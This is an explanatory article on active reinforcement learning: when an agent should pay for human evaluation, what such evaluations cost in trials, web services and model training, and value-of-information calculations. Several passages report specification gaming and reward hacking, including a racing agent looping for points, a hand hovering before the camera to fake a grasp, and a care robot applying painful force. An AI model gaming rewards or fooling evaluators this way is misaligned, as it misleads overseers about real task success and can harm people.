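# The cost of human feedback in reward learning, and when an agent should ask for it

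## Why do agents need people to evaluate them?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where reward is a number that measures how well it is doing. In textbook problems, the reward arrives automatically after every step, like points in a video game. Outside games, somebody has to decide what earns reward. Engineers can write a rule in advance, or people can watch the program and judge what it does. Watching takes time and money, so since the early 2010s researchers have studied when a program should ask a person for an evaluation and when it should rely on its own prediction.

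### Basic terms

A program learning to drive a car through a busy city is an *agent*. The *state* is its situation at a given moment, such as the car's position and speed, the traffic lights and a cyclist on the right. Braking, steering and waiting are *actions*. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) define it as a map from each state to a probability for every action. At an amber light, for example, one policy might brake nine times in ten and another might never brake.

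A *reward function* gives a number to each action in each state, say +1 for every hundred metres of progress and −50 for scraping a parked van. The sum of the rewards over a whole drive is the *return*, and the agent tries to make it as large as possible:

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Here T, the *horizon*, is the number of decisions in the drive. Many algorithms also give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its original value.

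Suppose the agent makes one choice each morning, between two fixed routes whose average quality it does not know, and nothing it does today affects tomorrow's choice. Researchers call this a *bandit*, after the slot machine, and call the routes its "arms". When the agent is driving, however, every action changes what comes next. A car that moves into the left lane has different options at the junction from one that stays in its lane. The standard model for this case is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP, which consists of the states and actions, the probability of moving from each state to each other state after each action, and the reward function. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there.

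### The argument for judging behaviour as it happens

An MDP has a slot for the reward function and offers no help in filling it. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, a paper they first presented at a 2016 workshop, argue that for some tasks a person should fill it gradually, while the agent works. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. Tasks such as driving in a busy city or holding a conversation turn on concepts like "safety" and "enjoyment". People understand these but struggle to put them into code, so writing the whole reward function by hand may cost too much.
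2. A person can instead watch the agent and judge its actions as they occur.
3. The person then has to judge only the situations the agent actually meets, and can ignore the rest.
4. This is still labour, and it can be expensive. In a clinical trial the reward is a patient's outcome, which may take a costly medical test to measure.
5. So the agent should choose which of its actions to have judged.

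Krueger and colleagues offer the first premise as an observation, without data. If it is false, the rest of the argument hardly matters, because an engineer could write the rule once and nobody would need to watch the agent.

### How well do people write reward functions?

The most detailed evidence comes from driving. A driving reward has to cover progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the car, the passenger's comfort and the effect on everyone outside the car, and combine these into one number. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications that trained driving agents and examined ten of them closely. They compared an imaginary trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Nine of the ten publications gave enough detail to calculate both returns, and in seven of those nine, the trip that ended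 in a crash had the higher return.

The other two fared badly on a stricter test. For any reward function there is a success probability p at which setting out is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

G(parked) = p · G(arrival) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Suppose a designer gives 100 points for completing a 10 km trip, 0 for staying parked and a seemingly severe −900 for a crash halfway. The break-even p is 0.9, so driving scores the same as staying parked when there are nine completed trips for every crash, or one crash every 95 km. To require a million kilometres between crashes, the designer would need a penalty of about 10 million points, which few people would choose by intuition. Even the most cautious of the nine published functions would have scored driving at least as highly as staying parked for a driver that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for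 a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American.

One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety is irrelevant. The small penalties also have a practical defence, since an agent that drives badly at first and is penalised heavily for each crash may simply learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start with a light penalty and raise it as the driving improves, so long as the true reward function stays fixed and separate. A collision is among the easiest parts of safety to detect, and the designers could code it well enough, but they misjudged how much it should weigh against everything else.

 

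People make mistakes when designing rewards even for a toy task. In a 2023 study, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to teach an agent to feed itself on a small grid. Food lies in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with 10% probability at each step. Its success is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. Each participant chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the participants' reward functions rewarded the right behaviour, but only 47% did when the two were in opposite corners.

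One participant assigned a reward of 1.0 to being fed and not thirsty, and 0.3 to being hungry and not thirsty. The best policy under that function is to stay at the water and drink forever, because the agent can collect up to 60 points at 0.3 a step without eating. Most participants (83%) had ranked the states by how good each looked in isolation, whereas the agent maximises the sum of rewards. Only 30% mentioned this difference. Most participants were students, 17 of them doctoral, so calling them experts is generous, but practitioners work in much the same way. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

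This supports the first premise less clearly than it seems to. Hunger on a grid is trivial to code, since a reward of 1 when fed and 0 otherwise would have worked with every available algorithm, yet 97% of the participants added something to it. People who judge an agent live can also make the same error. Booth and colleagues cite earlier work in which non-experts who gave feedback to an agent were short-sighted in the same way.

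Failures that anyone would spot on sight make a better case for the live judge. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score meant a good race, but players scored by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Despite catching fire, ramming other boats and never finishing the race, it scored on average 20% more than human players. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented this.

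*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) lists about 60 cases in which an agent satisfied its written objective without doing what the designer intended. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, and its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. A fuller rule would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the two blocks to line up, and a designer can easily forget one of these conditions. A written reward can also work in the situations where its designer tested it and fail in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the written reward only as evidence of what the designer wants, and has the agent act cautiously in situations the designer may not have considered.

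Language models now write reward functions too, and according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), these typically far surpass human-written ones. Usually the model proposes reward code, an agent trains on it, and the model revises the code based on the results, repeating the cycle. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) reports results for two such methods on 20 robot-hand tasks. With Eureka, a well-known method, 10.4% of the rewards led agents to score highly while failing the task, and another 21.2% gave no useful signal. The rates for URDP were lower, at 4.7% and 12.6%.

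Agents can also score well while behaving badly. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched what the trained agents did. Of 67 policies for simulated humanoids, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and all nine looked unnatural. A simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. The study had only two raters, but a larger sample isn't needed to see that this is unacceptable. Writing better code helps only if the target is right, and the benchmark's reward could itself be gamed. A scripted robot that hopped backwards earned about as much as the trained ones.

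### Where a program can check the answer

Some tasks do not need a human evaluator. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) distinguishes *verifiable* tasks, where a program can check whether the result is correct, from *unverifiable* ones, where correctness depends on preference or open-ended judgement. Much of mathematics and programming is verifiable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a language model to reason by scoring its answers with written rules alone. The model put its final answer in a set format, such as a box, and a program checked it. The developers chose not to use a learned predictor of quality because they had seen models exploit such predictors during large-scale training.

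The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that a later stage of the same model's training added rewards based on preferences, to cover helpfulness and safety. Agents therefore need human evaluation for some tasks but not others, and sometimes for only part of a task. A program can confirm that the car reached the station, but judging whether it drove considerately may take a person.

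### What a live judge adds

The second premise, that people can judge what they cannot specify, has good support. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which they saw no clear way to write a reward. The training used 900 human comparisons of short video clips, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

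Judges do miss things, though. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand, from the same line of work, that learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it seemed to be grasping the object. The two raters in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* agreed well on whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) but much less on whether it had done so naturally (0.54). Their completion ratings tracked the benchmark closely for simple manipulation (0.78) but only weakly for the care robot (0.36), where success depends on forces that a video does not show. A judge watching footage may also not notice a harsh stop that a passenger can feel.

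The third premise saves labour, since nobody has to rate the millions of traffic situations that never arise. It also lets people judge the new states that the agent reaches as it learns, about which early judgements provide little information. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training, using a simulated judge that knew the true score. On the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies.

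*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the advantage theoretically for language models. Let C measure how poorly the starting model's outputs cover the ones that matter, and let ε be the acceptable error. In the paper's idealised setting, a learner that gets fresh judgements on its own latest outputs needs on the order of C · ln(1/ε) judgements, provided each batch is large enough. A learner restricted to the starting model's outputs needs at least on the order of C/ε². At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is about 4.6C judgements compared with at least 10,000C. Kim and colleagues note that developers still often collect human feedback in advance because gathering it live is slow and expensive.

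However, live judgement is not always necessary. On instruction-following, Liu and colleagues found that online training gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of offline training. The gap disappeared when they changed the training objective and kept the same offline data. This works only if the data consists of outputs the starting model was already fairly likely to produce.

### Forms of feedback

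A person can tell an agent how it is doing in several ways.

| Form | What the agent receives | In the driving example |
|---|---|---|
| Score | A number for an action or a stretch of behaviour | 7 out of 10 for a lane change |
| Comparison | Which of two stretches is better | The second approach to the junction beats the first |
| Demonstration | An example of the behaviour | A human drives the route |
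| Measured outcome | A reading of what happened | Whether the passenger arrived unhurt |

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) adds corrections, where a person changes what the agent did, and descriptions, which assign a value to every state or action with a certain feature. According to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), corrections usually accompany another form of feedback, whereas comparisons have often been used alone.

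People use scores unevenly, even though scores seem the most informative kind of feedback. Christiano and colleagues found that their raters gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. On simulated robots, learning from comparisons also worked much better than learning from exact scores, even though a comparison does not show how much better the winner was. On Atari games, neither was consistently better. Scores can also be ambiguous, since a passenger who gives a lane change 7 out of 10 may be rating that moment or the position it leaves the car in for the next junction. Krueger and colleagues note that an earlier system, TAMER, typically treats human signals as ratings of where an action leads, while theirs treats them as ratings of the moment itself.

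Demonstrations require no numerical scores, but someone has to be able to perform the task. A person can drive a car but can't realistically control a robot with many joints and a body unlike ours. Measured outcomes depend least on anyone's opinion, but they can take a long time to arrive, whereas Krueger and colleagues' model assumes that the agent sees a reward immediately if it asks for it.

### How the aim differs from active learning

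The fifth premise draws on *active learning*, a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm chooses which examples a person should label. To train an accurate predictor, an active learner might pick the thousand most informative photographs out of a million and ask what each one shows. The driving agent can also use one answer to inform many predictions, since a verdict on a lane change in rain is evidence about lane changes in drizzle. But its goal is to drive well, so it needs accurate predictions only where they would change what it does.

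*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial of two cheap treatments, where each additional patient costs £5,000 to evaluate. After 200 patients, the difference between the treatments is tiny. A researcher who wants precise success rates has much more reason to continue than someone who only wants to treat patients well, because if the treatments are nearly equal, picking the worse one does little harm.

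The same logic applies to parts of a journey. If the car must leave by the same driveway in the same way every morning, a score for that stretch cannot change any decision, no matter how uncertain the agent is about it. Schulze and Evans therefore look for information about the best policy and leave the rest of the reward function unknown.

Active learners can commonly choose from a pool of examples, but in the model of Krueger and colleagues, the agent can ask only about what it is doing at that moment. This is partly because the human may see features of the scene that the agent doesn't record. To find out how a person would rate its driving on an icy hill, a self-driving car has to drive up the hill, and whatever happens there counts towards its return whether or not it asks for the rating.

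## What does an evaluation cost in practice?

When an agent asks a person to evaluate its behavior, such as a car's descent of an icy hill, researchers usually represent the cost of the evaluation as a single number, c, called the *query cost*. In *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues count a step that earns reward r as worth r − c if the agent asks to see the reward, and r if it doesn't. An agent that asks n times therefore incurs a total query cost of c · n.

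That one number has to stand for several different costs. The most obvious is payment to a rater, a laboratory or a survey company. Expert time is a separate cost, because a doctor can't see patients while grading answers, even if the grading is paid. Delay is another cost. A surgeon has to wait five years to learn whether a patient survives that long after an operation, and has to treat other people in the meantime. If an agent may ask at any moment, someone has to be on call, and their employer pays for the time they spend waiting as well as answering. Users who rate a service give up some of their attention, usually without being paid. Measurement can also burden the people who undergo it, as a biopsy does.

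### Clinical trials

Estimates of a trial's cost per patient differ more than tenfold. *Tolerating bad health research* uses three: £2,987 for publicly funded trials in the UK, €9,758 for the average UK trial in 2012, and $41,413 for the pivotal trials (those a regulator relies on for its decision) behind drugs that the US approved between 2015 and 2017. In 2021 pounds, these are about £3,300, £9,400 and £35,900.

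Drug companies rarely publish the cost of a trial, so Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025) estimated it from company accounts in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*. They compared the research spending of 268 listed developers with the number of patient-months in their trials (a patient-month is one patient taking part for one month). Each extra patient-month was associated with $6,475 of extra spending when larger firms were given more weight, and $9,615 when all firms counted equally. At the lower figure, following one patient for a year costs about $78,000. This overstates the cost of the trial itself, because the accounts also include early laboratory research and overheads.

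The accounts of one clinical trial are public. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, tested shorter treatments for drug-resistant tuberculosis at six sites in Belarus, South Africa and Uzbekistan. Gotham, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Cost analysis of the TB-PRACTECAL clinical trial on novel tuberculosis treatment regimens*, categorised 3,483 items of spending. The total was €33.9 million for 552 patients, or €61,460 each. Only 410 patients completed the whole protocol, so the cost per completed patient was about €82,700. The total included some unusual spending, because the charity had to buy back-up generators and refurbish wards at some sites, and it paid for medicines that a manufacturer normally supplies free to a commercial trial.

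Only part of that money was spent on finding out whether the treatments worked. External diagnostic services accounted for 8% of the budget, about €4,800 a patient, and trial monitoring for another 10%. Site staff accounted for 32%, but the accounts don't separate the time they spent treating patients from the time they spent measuring them. In other trials, treatment can account for almost all of the cost. At one Spanish hospital, medicines made up €43.4 million of the €47.0 million cost of its cancer trials, according to *Financial impact of participating in oncology clinical trials in a tertiary hospital*.

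Gardner, Elfeky and colleagues (2022), in *A good use of time?*, looked only at measurement, using full timings for 134 trials. Collecting the *primary outcome*, the main result used to judge a trial, took a median of 56 hours across all of a trial's patients and visits. The secondary outcomes took a median of 191 hours. At £23.51 an hour, the rate for a research nurse in the UK's National Health Service, they calculated a median measurement cost of about £8,000 per trial. At the same rate, the primary outcome alone comes to about £1,300.

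These are minimum figures. For a blood test, Gardner and colleagues counted only the minutes it takes to draw the blood, leaving out the laboratory work, the patient's travel and the data checking. The figures ranged from £53 to £31.9 million per trial.

Whether c should be a few pounds or €61,460 depends on what would have happened without the evaluation. In active reinforcement learning, the agent takes the action anyway, and c is the extra cost of observing the result. A hospital that would treat the patient regardless should therefore count only the follow-up visits and tests, which might cost a few thousand euros or much less. Researchers who have to recruit and treat a patient specially should count the full cost of recruitment, treatment and follow-up. The £5,000 per patient in Schulze and Evans's example is therefore plausible if it covers only tests, but low if it covers a trial.

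### When outcomes are slow

An *adaptive trial* changes course based on early results, for example by dropping a treatment that seems not to work. It is the medical counterpart of an agent that learns while it acts. At planned interim analyses, researchers compare the *arms*, the groups of patients on each treatment. They often keep recruiting while they wait for the latest outcomes. The analysis comes too late to change which treatment the patients who join during this wait, called *pipeline* patients, start on.

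*Impact of Endpoint Delay on the Efficiency of Multi Arm Multi Stage Trials* (Mukherjee and Wason, 2025) works through an example trial with three new treatments and a control. The trial has up to four stages and needs 50 patients per arm at each, so it could enrol at most 800. Recruiting them all would take two years, at about 33 a month.

Suppose the first analysis, after 200 patients, rules out two of the treatments, and the third analysis reaches a decision on the remaining one. If outcomes were instant, the trial would need 200 patients for the first stage and 100 for each of the next two, or 400 in total. But if each outcome takes a year to observe, the researchers recruit another 400 patients while they wait for the first 200 results. They have therefore enrolled 600 patients before they can make their first decision, many of them on treatments the researchers are about to drop.

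To measure the damage, Mukherjee and Wason first calculate the saving from adapting, as a share of the N patients that a trial without interim analyses would need:

saving = (N − expected number of patients) / N

They then calculate how much of that saving the delay destroys:

loss = 100 × (saving without delay − saving with delay) / saving without delay

If a fixed trial needs 500 patients and an adaptive one needs 400 on average, the adaptive trial uses 20% fewer patients. If the delay raises the average to 460, the saving falls to 8%, which means 60% of it is lost. Mukherjee and Wason found that trials typically lose more than half of the saving once the delay is longer than a third of the recruitment period. The loss can exceed 100%, in which case the adaptive trial uses more patients than the fixed one.

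Other designs have the same problem. *Evaluating the Impact of Outcome Delay on the Efficiency of Sample Size Re-estimation* cites earlier findings that, in trials with repeated interim analyses, a delay of more than half the recruitment period may eliminate the benefit. In *A Bayesian adaptive design for biomarker trials with linked treatments*, the outcome takes six months to observe, so a trial that recruited everyone within six months could not adapt at all.

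Researchers can stop recruiting while they wait for results, but then the trial takes longer. They can also use an earlier sign, such as whether a tumour has shrunk, in place of survival. According to *When to keep it simple*, that sign has to be highly predictive of the outcome that matters. *Two-stage group-sequential designs with delayed responses* also raises an ethical concern about delay. If researchers decide without the results of patients whose outcomes are still pending, they have treated those patients without using their data.

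Trial accounts also leave out most of what patients give. *Patient Participation in Clinical Trials of Oncology Drugs and Biologics Preceding Approval* points out that participants submit to screening and research procedures, forgo standard care and put mental effort into understanding the protocol. The tuberculosis trial's protocol planned 22 clinic visits over 108 weeks. Some of this effort is wasted. Gardner and colleagues cite a review of 308 trials in which researchers fully published only 47% of the outcome data they collected.

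### Web services

At the other extreme, some services get feedback without asking for it. A search engine records what its users click, and Tucker and colleagues consider clicks accurate enough for search and advertising. The service has to store the data, but an extra click costs it practically nothing.

People click before they see the content, so a click shows only that the headline looked interesting, and a misleading headline can look very interesting. If the service wants its users to be satisfied, it needs another way to find out whether they are.

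A company can survey its users directly. This costs the company little, and most of the burden falls on the users. If a million people each spend five seconds answering, they give up about 1,400 hours in total, which don't appear in the company's accounts. People also get tired of questions, so a survey today may lower the quality of the answers next month. And the users who reply may differ from those who don't, which matters if the company uses their answers to predict everyone's.

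Human assessors can stand in for the user. Tucker and colleagues give the example of a recommendation service that wants to know how much value people get from it overall, and has to decide when an assessor's feedback is worth paying for. An assessor can study a recommendation for longer than a user would. But the assessor has to guess what the user wanted, so their judgement may still be wrong even though it costs the service more.

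In content moderation, a click on a message doesn't show whether the message broke the rules, and Tucker and colleagues note that accurate labels for violations still depend on people. Some messages disappear so quickly that the service must decide what to do before anyone could look at them. A person can judge the decision afterwards, but that only improves later decisions. This setting fits active reinforcement learning very well. Moderators also have to look at material that most people would pay to avoid, and an hourly wage may not fully compensate them for that.

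### Language models

Developers of language models buy human judgement in large quantities. Zhu and Kang tried to compare this spending with the cost of computing in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. They added up the estimated 2024 revenue of major labelling companies, such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, and the reported computing costs of training leading models from that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The labelling total was about 3.1 times the computing total.

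The comparison is rough. The companies' revenue stands in for what developers spent on labelling, but it comes from all their customers, including any who had nothing to do with those models. It also leaves out labelling that developers did in-house. The computing total leaves out more, because it covers only the final training run of each model and excludes earlier experiments and the cost of building data centres. If developers spent a little over twice as much on experiments as on final runs, computing cost more than labelling.

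Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. The first figure probably does not reflect growth in the whole market. Scale AI alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024, so 88-fold growth would mean that all the companies together earned at most a few tens of millions the year before. Zhu and Kang attribute the figure largely to Mercor, which was growing from almost nothing, and do not expect such growth to continue.

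SkyRL-SQL is a model that turns questions in plain English into database queries. Its training used $360 of computing and 600 annotations, which Zhu and Kang estimate cost about $60,000 to produce, 167 times as much as the computing. For MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, they estimate that about 140,000 training examples cost $14 million, compared with $500,000 for computing.

Both estimates assume about $100 per example, and the second also assumes that people labelled all the data, though some of it could have come from other models. Zhu and Kang reply that labelling would still cost more than computing if their prices were ten times too high. They are correct, because even at $10 per example the price would be above the break-even point, which is $3.57 for MiniMax-M1 and 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL. At $50 an hour, 60 cents buys 43 seconds of work.

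An annotation of this kind also differs from a rating because it can be reused. Once a person has supplied a problem and its solution, a program that can check answers can score any number of attempts, so the $100 pays for many evaluations. When only a person can judge the result, someone has to judge every new attempt the developer wants to score.

### Prices in late 2026

The market has grown quickly since 2024. Mercor, which hires professionals to write and grade training material, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents seen by The Information (*Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*). About 91% of that revenue came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. In November, Mercor's chief executive announced in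 *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that investors had valued the company at $20 billion and that its network had more than five million experts. The Information also reports that a competitor, Handshake, increased its annualised revenue from AI training from $550 million in January to nearly $1 billion.

Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary by 茄子 (2026) of The Information's reporting. Contractors would have received roughly $410 million in six months. At that rate, a developer pays about $150 for every $100 that reaches an expert, so wages understate the price of an evaluation by about a third.

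Advertised wages vary widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, gives rates of $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), from AITraining.jobs, a job board that tracks the field, put the median advertised rate much lower, at $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, with a typical range of $35 to $150. The site's breakdown by profession, *The AI Training Rate Card*, gives median rates that vary by platform, from $20 to $141 for law and from $37 to $180 for medicine and nursing. Part of the spread reflects hiring in different countries. Advertisements also don't show how many hours of work people get.

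The cost of a query is the evaluator's hourly wage multiplied by the time each judgement takes. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, so at $50 an hour each comparison would cost under 6 cents. A lawyer on $400 an hour who spends 30 minutes checking a contract written by a model costs $200, more than 3,000 times as much, not counting the labelling company's share.

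### What a single number leaves out

| Kind of cost | How well c captures it |
|---|---|
| Payment | Well, if each evaluation has a similar price |
| Expert time | Well, unless experts are so scarce that more money does not buy more hours |
| Being on call | Badly, because the employer pays by the hour |
| User attention | Only if someone puts a price on it |
| Burden on those measured | Only if someone puts a price on it |
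| Delay | Hardly at all |

A constant price per evaluation is often a fair approximation. Mulcahy and colleagues found that a 1% rise in patient-months went with a 0.92% rise in research spending when they gave larger firms more weight, which is nearly proportional. With equal weights, the rise was only 0.62%, so smaller firms may fit the assumption less well. Some costs also come before the first query. The tuberculosis trial spent 15% of its budget before it enrolled anyone. Such spending matters when deciding whether to run a trial, but not when deciding whether to evaluate one more patient.

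When a rater is paid to be on call, the average cost of an answer differs from the cost of the next one. Suppose a rater earns $50 an hour and needs a minute to answer each question. If the agent keeps the rater busy, each answer costs 83 cents. If it asks only six questions an hour, each answer costs $8.33, but a seventh would cost nothing extra because the rater is already being paid. An agent that uses $8.33 as its query cost will leave the rater idle when it could have learned something for free, but setting the query cost to zero ignores the cost of having a rater at all.

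Burdens on patients and users can be included in c, but somebody has to decide how much weight to give them, and the organisation running the agent has little reason to count burdens that fall on other people. Even money has to be converted into the same units as the reward, and the conversion rate can't be found in the organisation's accounts. If a cure counts as a reward of 1, tests costing €4,800 have a query cost of 0.1 when a cure is valued at €48,000, and 0.01 when it is valued at €480,000.

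Delay is the hardest cost to include in a model, because it changes what the agent knows when it acts. In Mukherjee and Wason's example, even if outcomes were free to measure, delay would make the trial enrol 600 patients when it needed 400. Krueger and colleagues' model can't account for those extra 200 patients, because its agent sees a reward as soon as it requests one.

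## When is one evaluation worth its price?

In Schulze and Evans's trial, two treatments look almost equally good after 200 patients, and evaluating one more patient costs £5,000. Whether the doctors should pay depends on how many patients will follow, how much a successful treatment is worth, and how likely the next result is to change their choice of treatment. A standard bandit algorithm does not account for the £5,000 because it is designed for problems where every result is free.

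### The formal model

Active reinforcement learning (ARL) makes the price part of the problem. An ARL problem is an MDP with a horizon of T steps, plus a query cost c greater than zero. At each step t, the agent chooses an action and also chooses whether to query. Let qₜ be 1 if it queries and 0 if it doesn't. The action earns a reward rₜ either way, but the agent sees that reward only if qₜ = 1. Its return is

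G = (r₁ − c·q₁) + (r₂ − c·q₂) + … + (r_T − c·q_T)

Rewards count in full even when the agent doesn't observe them, since a patient on a useless drug stays ill whether or not a doctor checks. The agent knows c and T from the start but has to learn the reward function, and often the transition probabilities too.

When c is larger than anything the agent could gain from knowing more, it should never query and should act on its current beliefs. When c is close to zero, it can query at every step and use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. In between, it needs a way to estimate the value of an answer before seeing it.

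### The value of information

Decision theorists solved a simpler version of this problem long before ARL. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, consider the director of a clinic who has to decide whether to replace an old drug with a new one. The director can decide now or run a test first. Let u(a, θ) be the benefit of choosing drug a when the new drug's true success rate is θ, and let z be the result of the test. Two quantities matter:

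EVPI = E[ maxₐ u(a, θ) ] − maxₐ E[ u(a, θ) ]

EVSI = E[ maxₐ E[ u(a, θ) | z ] ] − maxₐ E[ u(a, θ) ]

The last term in both lines is the benefit the director expects from choosing immediately. The *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI) is the average improvement from learning θ exactly before choosing. The *expected value of sample information* (EVSI) is the average improvement from seeing z and updating the estimate of θ before choosing. Krueger and colleagues apply this to ARL with the rule that the agent should query when the EVSI of seeing the reward is larger than c.

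The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is zero when the agent would make the same decision whatever the answer. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013; first presented in 1991) makes this point about medical tests.

Raiffa and Schlaifer suggest that the director measure benefits and costs in patients cured, and convert the drug's other features to that unit too. Suppose the new drug has such unpleasant side effects that the director would adopt it only if it cured at least five more patients in every hundred. The director can then subtract five percentage points from its success rate and continue the analysis as before.

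### A new treatment against a familiar one

Suppose the old treatment succeeds half the time, and the doctors consider every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely for the new one (a *uniform prior*). They test the new treatment on one patient, and then N more patients need treatment. How much is that one evaluation worth?

1. Before the test, the doctors expect the new treatment to succeed half the time, the same as the old one. They therefore expect N/2 successes whichever they choose.
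2. The test has a 1/2 chance of success.
3. With a uniform prior, s successes in n tests give an estimated success rate of (s + 1)/(n + 2). After one success the estimate is 2/3, so the doctors switch to the new treatment and expect N × (2/3 − 1/2) = N/6 extra successes.
4. After a failure the estimate is 1/3. The doctors keep the old treatment and gain nothing.
5. The evaluation is therefore worth 1/2 × N/6 = N/12 successes.

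With 120 patients to follow, this comes to 10 successes. An evaluation that costs £5,000 is worth buying if each success is worth more than £500.

Knowing the new treatment's exact success rate would be worth N/8, or 15 successes, so a single result provides two-thirds of the value of perfect information. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) proves that the best policy buys, on average, at most EVPI/c evaluations, which is the expected value of perfect information divided by the cost of one evaluation. If a success is worth £1,000, a £5,000 evaluation costs the equivalent of 5 successes, so the doctors should buy at most three on average. They should stop after one, because whatever its result, perfect information would then be worth only another 5 successes, and a second test would cost that much but be worth less.

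The limit applies to the average, and an unlucky tester can rightly spend far more. Hay and colleagues give an example in which the new option's success rate is equally likely to be one-third or two-thirds, and the alternative succeeds half the time. A success followed by a failure returns the tester to their initial beliefs. If the first test was worth its cost, the next one is too, so testing can continue for as long as the results alternate.

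The same arithmetic applies to Schulze and Evans's trial. Suppose each treatment has succeeded in 60 of 100 patients, and 1,000 more patients will follow. One more success would raise a treatment's estimated rate from 59.8% to 60.2%. The next evaluation is worth about 2.3 successes, compared with 83 for the first test of a completely unknown treatment with the same number of patients to follow. If the evaluation costs £5,000, it is justified only if a success is worth more than about £2,100.

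If one treatment had instead succeeded 61 times and the other 60, no single result could reverse their order, so by this calculation the next evaluation would appear to be worth nothing.

### When one result cannot change the choice

A value of zero for one evaluation can be misleading, because two results might change a decision that one cannot. Suppose the old treatment succeeds 55% of the time and 1,000 patients will be treated afterwards. The doctors' beliefs about the new treatment's success rate follow a *Beta(5,5)* distribution, as they would if they had started from a uniform prior and then seen four successes and four failures. The doctors therefore estimate that rate at 50%.

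One more success raises the estimate to 6/11, or 54.5%, which is still below 55%. One more failure lowers it to 45.5%. The doctors keep the old treatment either way, so the EVSI of one result is zero, and an agent that considers only the next result would pay nothing for it.

But two successes in a row raise the estimate to 7/12, or 58.3%. The doctors could test one patient, test another only if the first test succeeds, and switch if both succeed. The chance of two successes is 1/2 × 6/11, or about 27%, and switching then gains 1,000 × (58.3% − 55%), or about 33 successes. On average, the plan gains about 9 successes and needs 1.5 queries, because the doctors stop after the first query half the time.

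Giving the test patients a treatment that looks slightly worse loses only about 0.05 of a success in total. The plan is worth following if a query costs less than the value of about 6 successes, so at £5,000 a query, a success has to be worth more than about £830. By the one-step calculation, the plan would not have been worth following even if a success were worth £1 million.

The table shows the expected gain, in successes, if the doctors buy several results at once and then choose.

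| Results bought | Old treatment 50%, uniform prior, 120 patients | Old treatment 55%, Beta(5,5) prior, 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 9.1 |
| 3 | 12.0 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 12.9 | 16.1 |

The gains come in jumps. Even with a uniform prior, a second result adds nothing by itself. At most it can make the treatments look equally good, and then it doesn't matter which one the doctors choose. A second and third result together add 2 successes.

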